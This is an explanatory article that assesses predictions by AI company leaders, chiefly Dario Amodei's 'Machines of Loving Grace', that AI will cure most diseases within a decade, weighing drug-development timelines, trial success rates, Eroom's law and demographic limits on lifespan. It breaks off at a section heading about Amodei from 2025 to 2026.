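# Predictions by AI company leaders that AI will cure most diseases within a decade

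## What it means to cure most diseases, and how a new drug reaches patients

Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies have predicted that AI will end most human disease or fit decades of medical research into a few years. Dario Amodei guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 television interview that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). Sam Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer.

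Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was predicting the speed of research, on a timeline that starts only when powerful AI exists. Hassabis was talking about the health of the whole world. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke of a discovery without giving a date. Any one of these predictions could turn out right while the other two failed.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, and can complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world might limit them, a caveat Amodei repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Hassabis uses an older term that Amodei dislikes, artificial general intelligence (AGI), to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In the 2025 interview, Hassabis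 expected AGI in five to ten years.

### Cure, treatment and eradication

A cure is a treatment after which the disease is gone and the patient needs no further therapy. Hepatitis C can be cured with two or three months of antiviral tablets, which clear the virus from nearly everyone who completes the course. "Treatment" is broader and includes anything doctors do against a disease, whether or not it ends the disease. Most cancer drugs treat without curing, and Amodei notes that the average one adds a few months of life, with significant side effects.

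Managing a disease means controlling it for as long as the patient lives. Fermaglich and Miller (2023), who work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, give HIV as an example in *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*. They describe how antiviral drugs turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. Patients have to keep taking the drugs because the virus comes back if they stop.

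Prevention keeps people from falling ill, as the measles vaccine does. Eradication removes a disease from the entire human population, after which nobody needs the vaccine. Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated, as the World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980. Vaccination achieved this even though doctors never had a cure for smallpox.

People who talk about the end of disease tend not to distinguish between these meanings. Amodei hopes that today's children will grow up to hear any mention of disease the way their parents hear "scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague", but medicine dealt with those three in quite different ways. Vitamin C both prevents and cures scurvy. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories. Plague still infects people every year, and antibiotics cure it if treatment starts early enough. Hardly anyone in a rich country fears any of the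 three, and that may be the outcome Amodei has in mind.

Whether a prediction about disease has come true can depend on whether it is judged by cures or by deaths. Deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023, according to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), and the disease dropped from seventh to twenty-second among the world's causes of death. Yet only a handful of patients, all of whom received stem-cell transplants, have been free of HIV without continued drugs. Judged by cures, HIV would therefore count as a failure, even though the fall in deaths would rank among the great successes of the century.

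### Most diseases, by name or by burden

"Most diseases" can mean either most of the thousands of named conditions or the much shorter list that causes most death and disability.

Nearly all named diseases are rare. US law calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. NCATS's *Our Impact on Rare Diseases*, a page from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), counts more than 10,000 rare diseases, of which only a few hundred have a safe and effective treatment. But the FDA's website gives more than 7,000, and Citeline's *6,000, 7,000, 10,000?* points out that the NIH moved from 7,000 to 10,000 within a year. The total depends heavily on whether a disorder with a dozen genetic causes is counted as one disease or twelve.

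Few rare diseases have an approved treatment, whichever of these totals is used. Fermaglich and Miller studied the FDA's records of drugs with "orphan" status, which gives makers of rare-disease medicines tax credits and a period of market protection. Between 1983 and 2022 the agency approved at least one such drug for 392 diseases, or 4 to 6% of the estimated total. For 1,079 diseases, or 11 to 15%, someone had at least developed a drug that showed some promise. The congressional auditor GAO also gave 5% as the share with an approved treatment in 2024. The number of drugs has kept growing, reaching about 800 in January 2026 (AJMC, 2026). But new drugs are often for diseases that already have several, and 15 of the 25 rare diseases with the most approvals up to 2022 were cancers. Fermaglich and Miller also warn that approved drugs do not always cure or even slow the disease, so the share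 of rare diseases with a cure must be smaller than 5%.

Going from 392 diseases to the halfway mark of 5,000 in ten years would mean adding about 460 a year, compared with an average of about ten a year over four decades. Drug companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Even if each one treated a disease that had no treatment before, a decade at that rate would add fewer than 800. On this reading of "most diseases", developing one drug per disease cannot reach the goal at anything like the present pace, and success would need methods that each work for many diseases. NCATS is pursuing such methods with its gene-targeted approaches for whole groups of rare disorders.

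Measured by deaths, however, the burden is concentrated in a few causes. About 61 million people died in 2023, and WHO attributes 54% of those deaths to ten causes. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, killed 9.5 million people, or 16% of the total. Stroke accounted for 11% and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways, for 6%. Together, these three conditions caused a third of all deaths. Dementia, diabetes and lung cancer each killed around two million people.

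Death counts leave out diseases that disable people without killing them, so researchers also use the disability-adjusted life year, which is one lost year of healthy life. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people live with an illness, weighted by its severity. Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, estimated the world's total for 2023 at 2.80 billion such years, of which noncommunicable diseases caused 1.80 billion. The five largest causes were ischaemic heart disease, disorders of newborns, stroke, lower respiratory infections and diabetes, which together made up a quarter of the total. Years lived with illness or injury made up a little over a third. The largest contributors to that share were low back pain, depression and anxiety, none of which is among WHO's leading causes of death.

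Hay and colleagues also traced almost half of the total disease burden to risk factors that people or governments can change, such as high blood pressure, smoking and air pollution. Prevention could therefore eliminate much of the world's ill health without any new cures.

Curing 6,000 inherited disorders would satisfy the first reading of "most diseases" but would barely change WHO's ranking. It would still be an enormous gain, since rare diseases together affect more than 30 million Americans. Curing heart disease, stroke and a dozen other common conditions would satisfy the second reading, even though thousands of named diseases would remain. The "end of disease" that Hassabis describes would require both.

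### From target to patient

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity researchers want to raise, lower or block. Chemists then test large collections of molecules, keep the few that have some of the desired effect, and alter them repeatedly until one looks good enough to develop. That molecule is the drug candidate. Finding the target and designing the molecule are separate problems. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes small firms with AI-enabled programs, most of which use AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. Fewer use it to find a new target.

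Researchers then test the candidate on cells and animals to check for poisonous effects and look for a dose that might be safe in people. Most compounds never reach human testing, but figures for this stage are rough, partly because companies seldom publish what they abandon.

The candidates that remain enter clinical trials, which run in sequence because each phase supplies the dose and safety data for the next. The table below gives the length and group size of each phase, taken from the FDA's public guide to drug development. The pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which analyzes industry data for 2014 to 2023. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 candidates.

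| Step | What happens | Typical length | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to test safety | Several months | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients; researchers look for an effect and a dose | Several months to 2 years | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients; researchers test for benefit | 1 to 4 years | 55% | 72 |
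| Regulatory review | Officials examine the evidence and decide | 6 to 10 months | 92% | 67 |

About one candidate in fifteen gets from its first human trial to approval. The rate used to be higher. A widely cited 2014 paper put it at 10.4%, according to Daniel Chancellor (2024) of the data company Citeline. The failure rate is highest in phase 2, when researchers give the drug to a larger number of patients with the disease to find out whether it works. The most common reason for failure in phases 2 and 3 is that the drug does not work well enough, followed by safety problems. Often the drug acts on its target as intended but does not stop the disease, because the target matters less in people than it did in mice.

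The lengths in the table add up to less than eight years even at the long end, but the median time from first human trial to approval was 10 years in 2025. That figure comes from *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs trials for drug makers. The median had fallen from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported, before rising in 2025. Part of the extra time is spent enrolling patients, which took the median trial more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). Another part is idle time between trials, which grew by three months that year.

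Hassabis told CBS News that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. But IQVIA's ten years begin after the design is finished. A company that could design a perfect molecule in an afternoon would still need nearly all of that decade unless the trials changed.

The work of developing a drug can be divided into thinking and waiting. The thinking includes choosing a target, designing a molecule, planning a trial and interpreting its results. Researchers wait for cells to grow, which Amodei says takes days or weeks per experiment, and for animals to age and sicken, which takes months. In human trials the wait lasts years, since a study of whether patients live five years longer cannot be finished in two. Recruitment is also mostly waiting, although better planning can shorten it. The gaps between trials involve both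 thinking and waiting, because companies spend them analysing data, raising money and talking to regulators.

Better thinking could greatly reduce the failure rate even if it didn't speed up development. Suppose wiser choices of target doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 56% and changed nothing else. Then 133 of the 1,000 candidates would reach patients instead of 67, but the median drug would still take about ten years. At that pace, a drug approved in 2035 would have had its first human trial around 2025. Amodei argues that drugs with large effects get through much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did in nine months, but how far that holds for other diseases is sharply disputed.

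After approval, somebody still has to make the drug, pay for it and get it to the people who need it. Amodei is optimistic about this and argues that medicine, once developed, has an unusually good record of reaching people. The fall in HIV deaths supports him. But drugs that cure malaria and tuberculosis and control HIV have existed for decades, and all three diseases were still among the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries in 2023, according to the WHO.

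### AlphaFold, and why a shape is not yet a drug

The strongest precedent that AI leaders cite is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to read from a gene, but the shape is hard to work out from the sequence. Laboratories could spend years establishing the shape of one protein by experiment. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence, and CBS News reported that it did this for 200 million proteins in one year. The work earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

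A protein's shape shows a drug designer where a molecule might attach. It does not show whether the protein is involved in the disease, or whether blocking it would help or harm the patient. A molecule that attaches also has to survive digestion and the liver, reach the right tissue, and avoid affecting thousands of similar proteins. Later versions of AlphaFold predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together, which helps with designing the molecule, but researchers still have to answer the other questions by testing in cells, animals and people. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle but also "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

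Researchers can find a drug without knowing the shape of the protein it acts on, as they did for cystic fibrosis. Geneticists identified the faulty gene in 1989, and with it the protein to target, a channel in the cell membrane called CFTR. The first drug to act on that protein, ivacaftor, won FDA approval in 2012. Its makers found it by testing huge numbers of compounds on cells. Structural biologists didn't publish the shape of the human protein until 2017. Ivacaftor and its successors have added years to patients' lives, but patients take them every day because the drugs manage the disease without curing it.

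## Dario Amodei's 2024 essay: a century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei made his prediction in a long, footnoted essay published in October 2024, whereas Hassabis made his in an interview and Altman made his in a short post. Amodei bases his forecast for medicine on a series of claims about how biology makes progress. Before he worked on AI, he developed ways of measuring proteins and built probes for studying small groups of neurons, and he draws on that experience throughout the essay.

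Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and set the question of timing aside. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the results would come between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote. He described the exercise as guesswork, hoped that a group of specialists would write a better version, and warned that his list of outcomes "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

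### Returns to intelligence

Amodei takes a position between two views he thinks are wrong. Some people expect a superhuman intelligence to transform the world within days by solving every scientific and practical problem. He objects that experiments and hardware take time, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Others suspect that missing data and social habits limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He takes this worry seriously, but says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make fast progress.

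Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little once it has run out of planes. He wants people to think about intelligence the same way and ask how much faster a task would go with more or better thinking and everything else unchanged. He calls the answer the returns to intelligence. They are high for proving a theorem and close to zero for waiting for a cell culture to grow.

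His essay lists five factors that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help them much.
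- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei puts the legal requirements on clinical trials here.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

In biology, he expects slow experiments, poor data and complexity to be the main limits, along with human constraints once trials begin. He also expects most of these limits to loosen over time. AI might develop a cell-based test that replaces an animal experiment, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. A sufficiently capable AI could therefore get around many obstacles in fifty years that would still limit it after five.

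### Why he expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do. It would choose the questions, design the experiments and run them through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods. Many biologists doubted that AI would do much for their field. Amodei understands why, since mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists had been bringing their methods to biology for 30 years, with good results but no transformation. A common view was that AI could analyse data better but could not produce more of it. He replies that this treats AI only as a tool for analysis, and says people misunderstand this point most often.

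This premise is hard to dispute because it follows from his definition. A system that could not do these things would not be powerful AI in his sense, and his five to ten years would not have begun. But the definition does not establish how much of a biologist's work is thinking, and the virtual biologist still needs a person or a machine to handle lab mice.

Amodei then writes that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, together "arguably drive >50% of progress" in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or for changing them precisely. His examples include better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack the disease. He thinks everything else in medicine mostly follows from discoveries like these.

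It is unclear how to measure a percentage of progress, so both figures are best read as the impressions of someone who has worked in the field. The list is reasonable, but the work that "mostly follows" a discovery can take many years. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. Biologists recognised the tool's importance almost at once, but regulators did not approve the first medicine that uses it, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders, until late 2023.

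Amodei's argument depends mostly on his next claim, that such discoveries depend on talent. He believes they would come at least ten times as fast with many more gifted researchers. He points out that very few people make them, and often the same people more than once, which suggests skill more than random search. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often scrappy efforts that few people believed in at first, so he doubts that money was the main factor.

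The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In 1987, Japanese researchers found an odd pattern of repeated DNA in a bacterium but did not know its function. In 2005, once biologists had sequenced enough viruses for comparison, several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the pattern was part of an immune defense. Another group identified a missing component in 2011, and the gene-editing paper followed a year later. A cleverer reader of the literature might have saved some of those 25 years, but for much of that time the necessary facts had not been discovered. Amodei himself calls this serial dependence, meaning that researchers have to make one discovery before they can start on the next.

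His other evidence is open to similar doubts. A scientist with one famous discovery gets the money, students and equipment to make another, so repeat success partly reflects resources. He also mentions the long lack of support for the inventor of mRNA vaccines, but that example shows a shortage of backing rather than talent. AI could still help in such cases, since a company running millions of copies of a model could assign a few thousand to ideas that no committee would fund. Talent surely matters a great deal, but these examples give much weaker support for a factor of ten.

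Amodei accepts that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but thinks that many of the big ones, "perhaps most", are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that scientists who were better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of them. Besides AlphaFold, he points to AlphaProteo, a later Google DeepMind system that designs new proteins. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and suggests imagining what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring.

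Amodei is very sceptical about a century of progress in one year because too many things would need to go right the first time, from animal experiments to the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Each experiment has a delay that no amount of thinking removes, and researchers need some minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn what they cannot deduce. Yet he is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The two positions are consistent if the limit is a fixed delay, because one year leaves time for hardly any rounds of experiments, while in ten years many projects could go through several rounds in parallel.

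### The arithmetic of ten times faster

Research at ten times the normal rate fits a century of progress into ten years only if no slower step holds it back. Suppose AI makes 70% of the work ten times faster but can't speed up the other 30%, perhaps because it consists of waiting for animals to age. Research that used to take 10 years would then take 3.7 years, with 3 for the slow part and 0.7 for the rest. Because research would be only about 2.7 times as fast overall, a decade would yield about 27 years of progress, and a century of progress would take 37 years.

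Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run on more processors. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old pace and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. The table applies the formula to a decade of research.

| Share of the work that AI cannot speed up | Progress in ten years if the rest goes 10 times faster | Progress in ten years if the rest takes no time at all |
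|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 years | No limit |
| 5% | 69 years | 200 years |
| 10% | 53 years | 100 years |
| 30% | 27 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 18 years | 20 years |

If 30% of the work stays at its old pace, an AI ten times as fast as people would produce 27 years of progress in a decade, and even an infinitely fast one would produce only 33. Once the fixed share passes 10%, no amount of intelligence can produce a century of progress in ten years.

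Drug development already has an example of one fast stage inside a slow process. According to ProMarket, Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports going from choosing a target to a finished drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with the traditional four to six years. If that work used to take five years, and the trials and approval that follow take ten, which is IQVIA's median from first human trial to approval, the total falls from 15 years to 11.5. The whole process becomes about 1.3 times faster, even though Insilico's stage is more than three times faster.

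*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by a biotech investor in The Century of Biology, cites a 2024 report for the US health department that attributed 7% of a drug's direct costs to research before human trials. Even if all that research were free, a company would save only that 7%, unless the research also led to better drugs that failed less often.

Amodei's answer is to do many things at once, and it is a better answer than the table might suggest. Amdahl's law, used this way, gives the time needed for one chain of steps, but many chains can run in parallel. Suppose biologists make one big discovery a year, each after five years of work, and AI lets them start ten times as many projects. Only the old projects finish in the first five years, but then ten discoveries arrive every year, for a total of 55 over the decade instead of the usual ten. If AI also speeds up 70% of the work in each project tenfold,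 and the other 30% stays at its old pace, a project takes less than two years and the decade's total rises to about 83. At the old rate those discoveries would have taken about 83 years, which is well within his range of 50 to 100 years of progress.

Making these discoveries in parallel is possible only if they are independent and somebody supplies ten times as many laboratory benches, mice and technicians. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI could reduce the need for experiments by designing them better and learning more from the first round. But the steps from a new tool to an approved medicine still have to happen in sequence, so his forecast also depends on his disputed claim that very effective drugs can get through trials in about a year.

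### Slow cells and missing data

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology publisher Asimov Press, replied to Amodei within weeks in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). He found the vision inspiring but thought it gave too little attention to laboratory work. He argued that many of the bottlenecks in biology are biophysical rather than computational.

Some of them are slow. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology involves copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. Others are expensive. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, but the price of making DNA, which fell from about $20 a letter to $0.10, has not dropped since 2020. The work is also hard to hand to robots. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques,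 head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To find the leak, a robot would have had to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

The other difficulty is that biologists know too little about cells for anyone to predict their behavior by reasoning alone. If biologists move a plant gene into *E. coli*, they cannot tell in advance whether the bacterium will make a working protein. When researchers deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a simulation for running experiments in software, but McCarty points out that they first need far better measurements of real cells, including how they change from moment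 to moment. He thinks AI will speed up biology, but people must first make experiments faster and the data better.

Amodei had already conceded much of this, and McCarty quotes his passage on slow experiments and noisy data as a point of agreement. They differ mainly about the order of events: McCarty wants better experiments so that scientists can train better AI, whereas Amodei assumes an AI that is already better than the best biologists and can improve the experiments itself. McCarty says that none of his remedies needs AI, but they tend to support Amodei, because nearly all of them are engineering problems that more good researchers could solve sooner, and AI would probably speed them up. Laboratories could switch from *E. coli* to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or breed *E. coli* to grow faster. McCarty estimates that even a 10% improvement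 in a common method could save American researchers millions of hours a year.

The remaining objection is that progress would be delayed at the start. If researchers spent three of the ten years building instruments and gathering data, with discovery at its ordinary pace, and then worked at ten times that pace for the other seven, the decade would still produce 73 years of progress. That is less than Amodei's upper figure but more than his lower one. However, McCarty deliberately left out animal testing and clinical trials, which are slower than anything he describes. He also doubts that technical hurdles are biology's biggest challenge. When flood-resistant rice first reached South Asia, many farmers could not get it because other farmers would not trade with members of certain castes.

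### Eroom's law

Drug research became more expensive in the decades after 1950, despite better tools. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a small drug company, describes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* how the number of new drugs approved by the FDA per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. He and three colleagues named the trend in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

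Research tools improved enormously over much of the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and that the labour needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold. Genome sequencing is on Amodei's list of great discoveries, and it changed biology as much as he says, but the cost of a new drug kept rising.

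Scannell gives several reasons. Each new drug has to compete with older ones, which become very cheap once their patents expire, and over 90% of American prescriptions are now for these generics. Companies therefore turn to diseases where research has always done badly, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Regulators and the public also accept less risk than they did in the 1950s, when doctors used many patients as what he calls "experimental material".

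The explanation that matters most for AI concerns the models researchers use to test drugs before giving them to people, such as cell cultures, mice and computer simulations. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks drug candidates in nearly the same order as tests in patients would. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of the search for new drugs and measured predictive validity as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. They found that a gain of 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

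This is because good candidates are rare. If one candidate in 1,000 would work in patients, and a mouse test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad, then out of 10,000 candidates, 8 good ones and about 500 bad ones go on to human trials, where roughly 1 in 63 succeeds. Testing 100,000 candidates yields ten times as many of both, so the odds in the trials stay the same. If a better test passed only 1% of the bad ones and still 80% of the good ones, the original 10,000 would yield 8 good and about 100 bad, and about 1 trial in 13 would succeed.

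An AI that designs molecules quickly but tests them against the same poor models would only produce more bad candidates. Scannell told Pablo Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that feeding AI with data from such models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He called the wilder forecasts for AI in drug research "preposterous", though he thinks the tools are very useful.

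Eroom's law counts only partly against Amodei's claim, because it is about drugs per dollar and his claim is about discoveries per year. The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and has since approved about twice as many, so output never fell, but companies paid more and more for it. If AI made research labour very cheap, the number of drugs per dollar would rise. Still, decades of better tools and rising budgets before 2010 left the yearly number of new drugs about the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that medicine mostly follows once the tools exist.

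The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since then. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, found no sustained turnaround either. Large companies' expected return on research reached 7.0% in 2025, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, but it would have been 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes.

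The success rates of particular kinds of drug are better evidence for Amodei. The Century of Biology reports that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic data support how they are meant to work. Cheap sequencing made much of that data possible, so here a new measuring tool did lead to better medicines, as his theory requires. IQVIA (2026) also saw evidence that AI was raising success rates at small drug companies, but not the speed or efficiency of the industry as a whole.

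Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict much better what will happen in people. Scannell considers this kind of improvement the most valuable, but he doubts that it can happen quickly. Companies have little reason to pay for a better model, he told Lubroth, because rivals can copy the target as soon as the first results in patients become public. And nobody can be sure that a model predicts results in patients without comparing it with actual results, which are slow to get.

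He also suspects that the new tools will do little until people reorganise drug research around them, and borrows a comparison from the writer David Shaywitz. When American factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the old belts and shafts, and gained very little. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt the factories so that each workstation had its own power. Amodei expects AI to help people redesign institutions such as the clinical trial system, but for his forecast to hold, this would have to happen several times faster than it did with electricity.

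### What the compressed century would contain

Amodei gives seven outcomes for physical health. The first column of the table uses his wording.

| Outcome | What he expects | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| "Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease" | mRNA and similar technology leads towards "vaccines for anything" | Fast-evolving germs, such as drug-resistant strains in hospitals, may prevent complete success; worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
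| "Elimination of most cancer" | Falls of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Probably the hardest of these diseases to destroy fully; some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| "Very effective prevention and effective cures for genetic disease" | Embryo screening prevents most of it; a safer successor to CRISPR may cure most of it in living people | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to go |
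| "Prevention of Alzheimer's" | Better measurement reveals the cause, and fairly simple measures then have a good chance of preventing it | Damage that already exists may be very difficult to reverse |
| "Improved treatment of most other ailments" | Progress on diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune diseases and more; most seem easier than cancer or Alzheimer's | He gives no figure |
| "Biological freedom" | People control their weight, appearance and reproduction | Equal access around the world is an open question |
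| "Doubling of the human lifespan" | Life expectancy of 150 | Living as long as one wants may be biologically impossible |

Amodei predicts cures for far fewer diseases than a quick reading of the essay suggests. Among physical diseases, he uses the word "cure" in a headline only for genetic ones, which make up a large share of named diseases but a small share of deaths. He expects prevention and treatment of infectious disease, and prevention of Alzheimer's. He puts even heart disease in a "catch-all category" for which he expects better treatment, though he notes that deaths from it have already fallen by more than half.

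Amodei is bolder in his section on mental illness. He thinks most of it can probably be cured, including post-traumatic stress, depression, schizophrenia and addiction, though he admits he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He is less sure about conditions that may lie in the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. Embryo screening might prevent much mental illness, but many genes contribute to it, and parents could unknowingly select against good traits along with the disease. Curing depression alone would greatly reduce the world's disease burden.

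Several of the forecasts extend an existing trend, so readers can check whether the trend reaches far enough. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, which puts medicine on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 years and 95% in 148 years. The trend, if it holds, therefore supports "most cancer", but reaching the 95% figure would take more than a century of progress compressed into five to ten years. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster discovery would not speed up.

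News about infectious disease has been more encouraging for Amodei's forecast, though AI contributed little to the progress. McCarty cites lenacapavir, an HIV drug injected every six months, which was 100% protective in a 2024 trial with 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda. Preventing infection this way fits Amodei's prediction, although the drug would not eradicate HIV by itself.

### Living to 150

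Specialists have contradicted Amodei's prediction of a doubled human lifespan more directly than anything else on his list. He observes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and calls another doubling in the compressed 21st century "on trend". He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He guesses that researchers most need a reliable biological measure of ageing that stays accurate even when they design treatments to improve it. They could then test a treatment without waiting decades for people to die. He sees a chance of "escape velocity" once lifespans pass 150, with medicine extending life faster than people age. Aubrey de Grey presented this idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004).

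Demographers object that a second doubling could not happen the way the first did. Much of the 20th century's gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths among the young, and rich countries now have very few of those left to prevent. For example, if one baby in five dies at birth and everyone else lives to 75, life expectancy is 60. Saving all the babies raises it to 75, even though no adult lives longer than before.

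*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) compares the average lifespans of people born in different years in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the average in the best-performing countries rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years, and none of these generations is forecast to reach an average of 100. In Switzerland, which the researchers examined in detail, more than half of the slowdown occurs because death rates among children under five have little room left to fall. Some of the methods had been too pessimistic about earlier generations, but the errors were too small to explain the slowdown. Gains still slowed when the researchers assumed that death rates would fall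 twice as fast as forecast.

Life expectancy would not reach 150 in a century even at the old pace. Gains of 0.46 years per year would add 46 years to Amodei's figure of 75, for a total of about 121. At the forecast pace, a century would add 22 to 29 years.

Curing diseases of old age would add relatively few years of life, because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years. To add 75 years that way, medicine would have to cut death rates by a factor of more than 500. Slowing ageing itself would become the only realistic method long before that point.

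Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois, and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a paper published the same month as Amodei's essay. They found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose between 1990 and 2019 while maximum lifespan did not change, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). They thought it likely that at most 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100. They also considered radical life extension unlikely this century unless medicine can considerably slow the biological processes of ageing, a condition also included in sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary of the study.

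Amodei is betting on that exception. He says that slowing ageing would need different methods from those that saved children in the last century, and explains in a footnote that he is deliberately looking at the overall trend because smooth trends usually combine many different causes. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* makes a stronger argument, shared by people who work on longevity, that the old trends reveal little about what will happen once researchers try to treat ageing, because nobody was trying to then. Demographers have also been wrong about limits before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recounts that many in the 1960s believed there was little left to gain after the victories over infectious disease, but deaths from heart disease and stroke then fell sharply.

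So the trend does not support a lifespan of 150, but it is not the only argument for it. The rats and turtles show that lifespan is not fixed across the animal kingdom, although no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, let alone halve its pace. Amodei concedes in another footnote that such a treatment might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it, because the people who took it would still have to grow old.

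## Amodei from 2025 to the Anthropic share sale of November 2026

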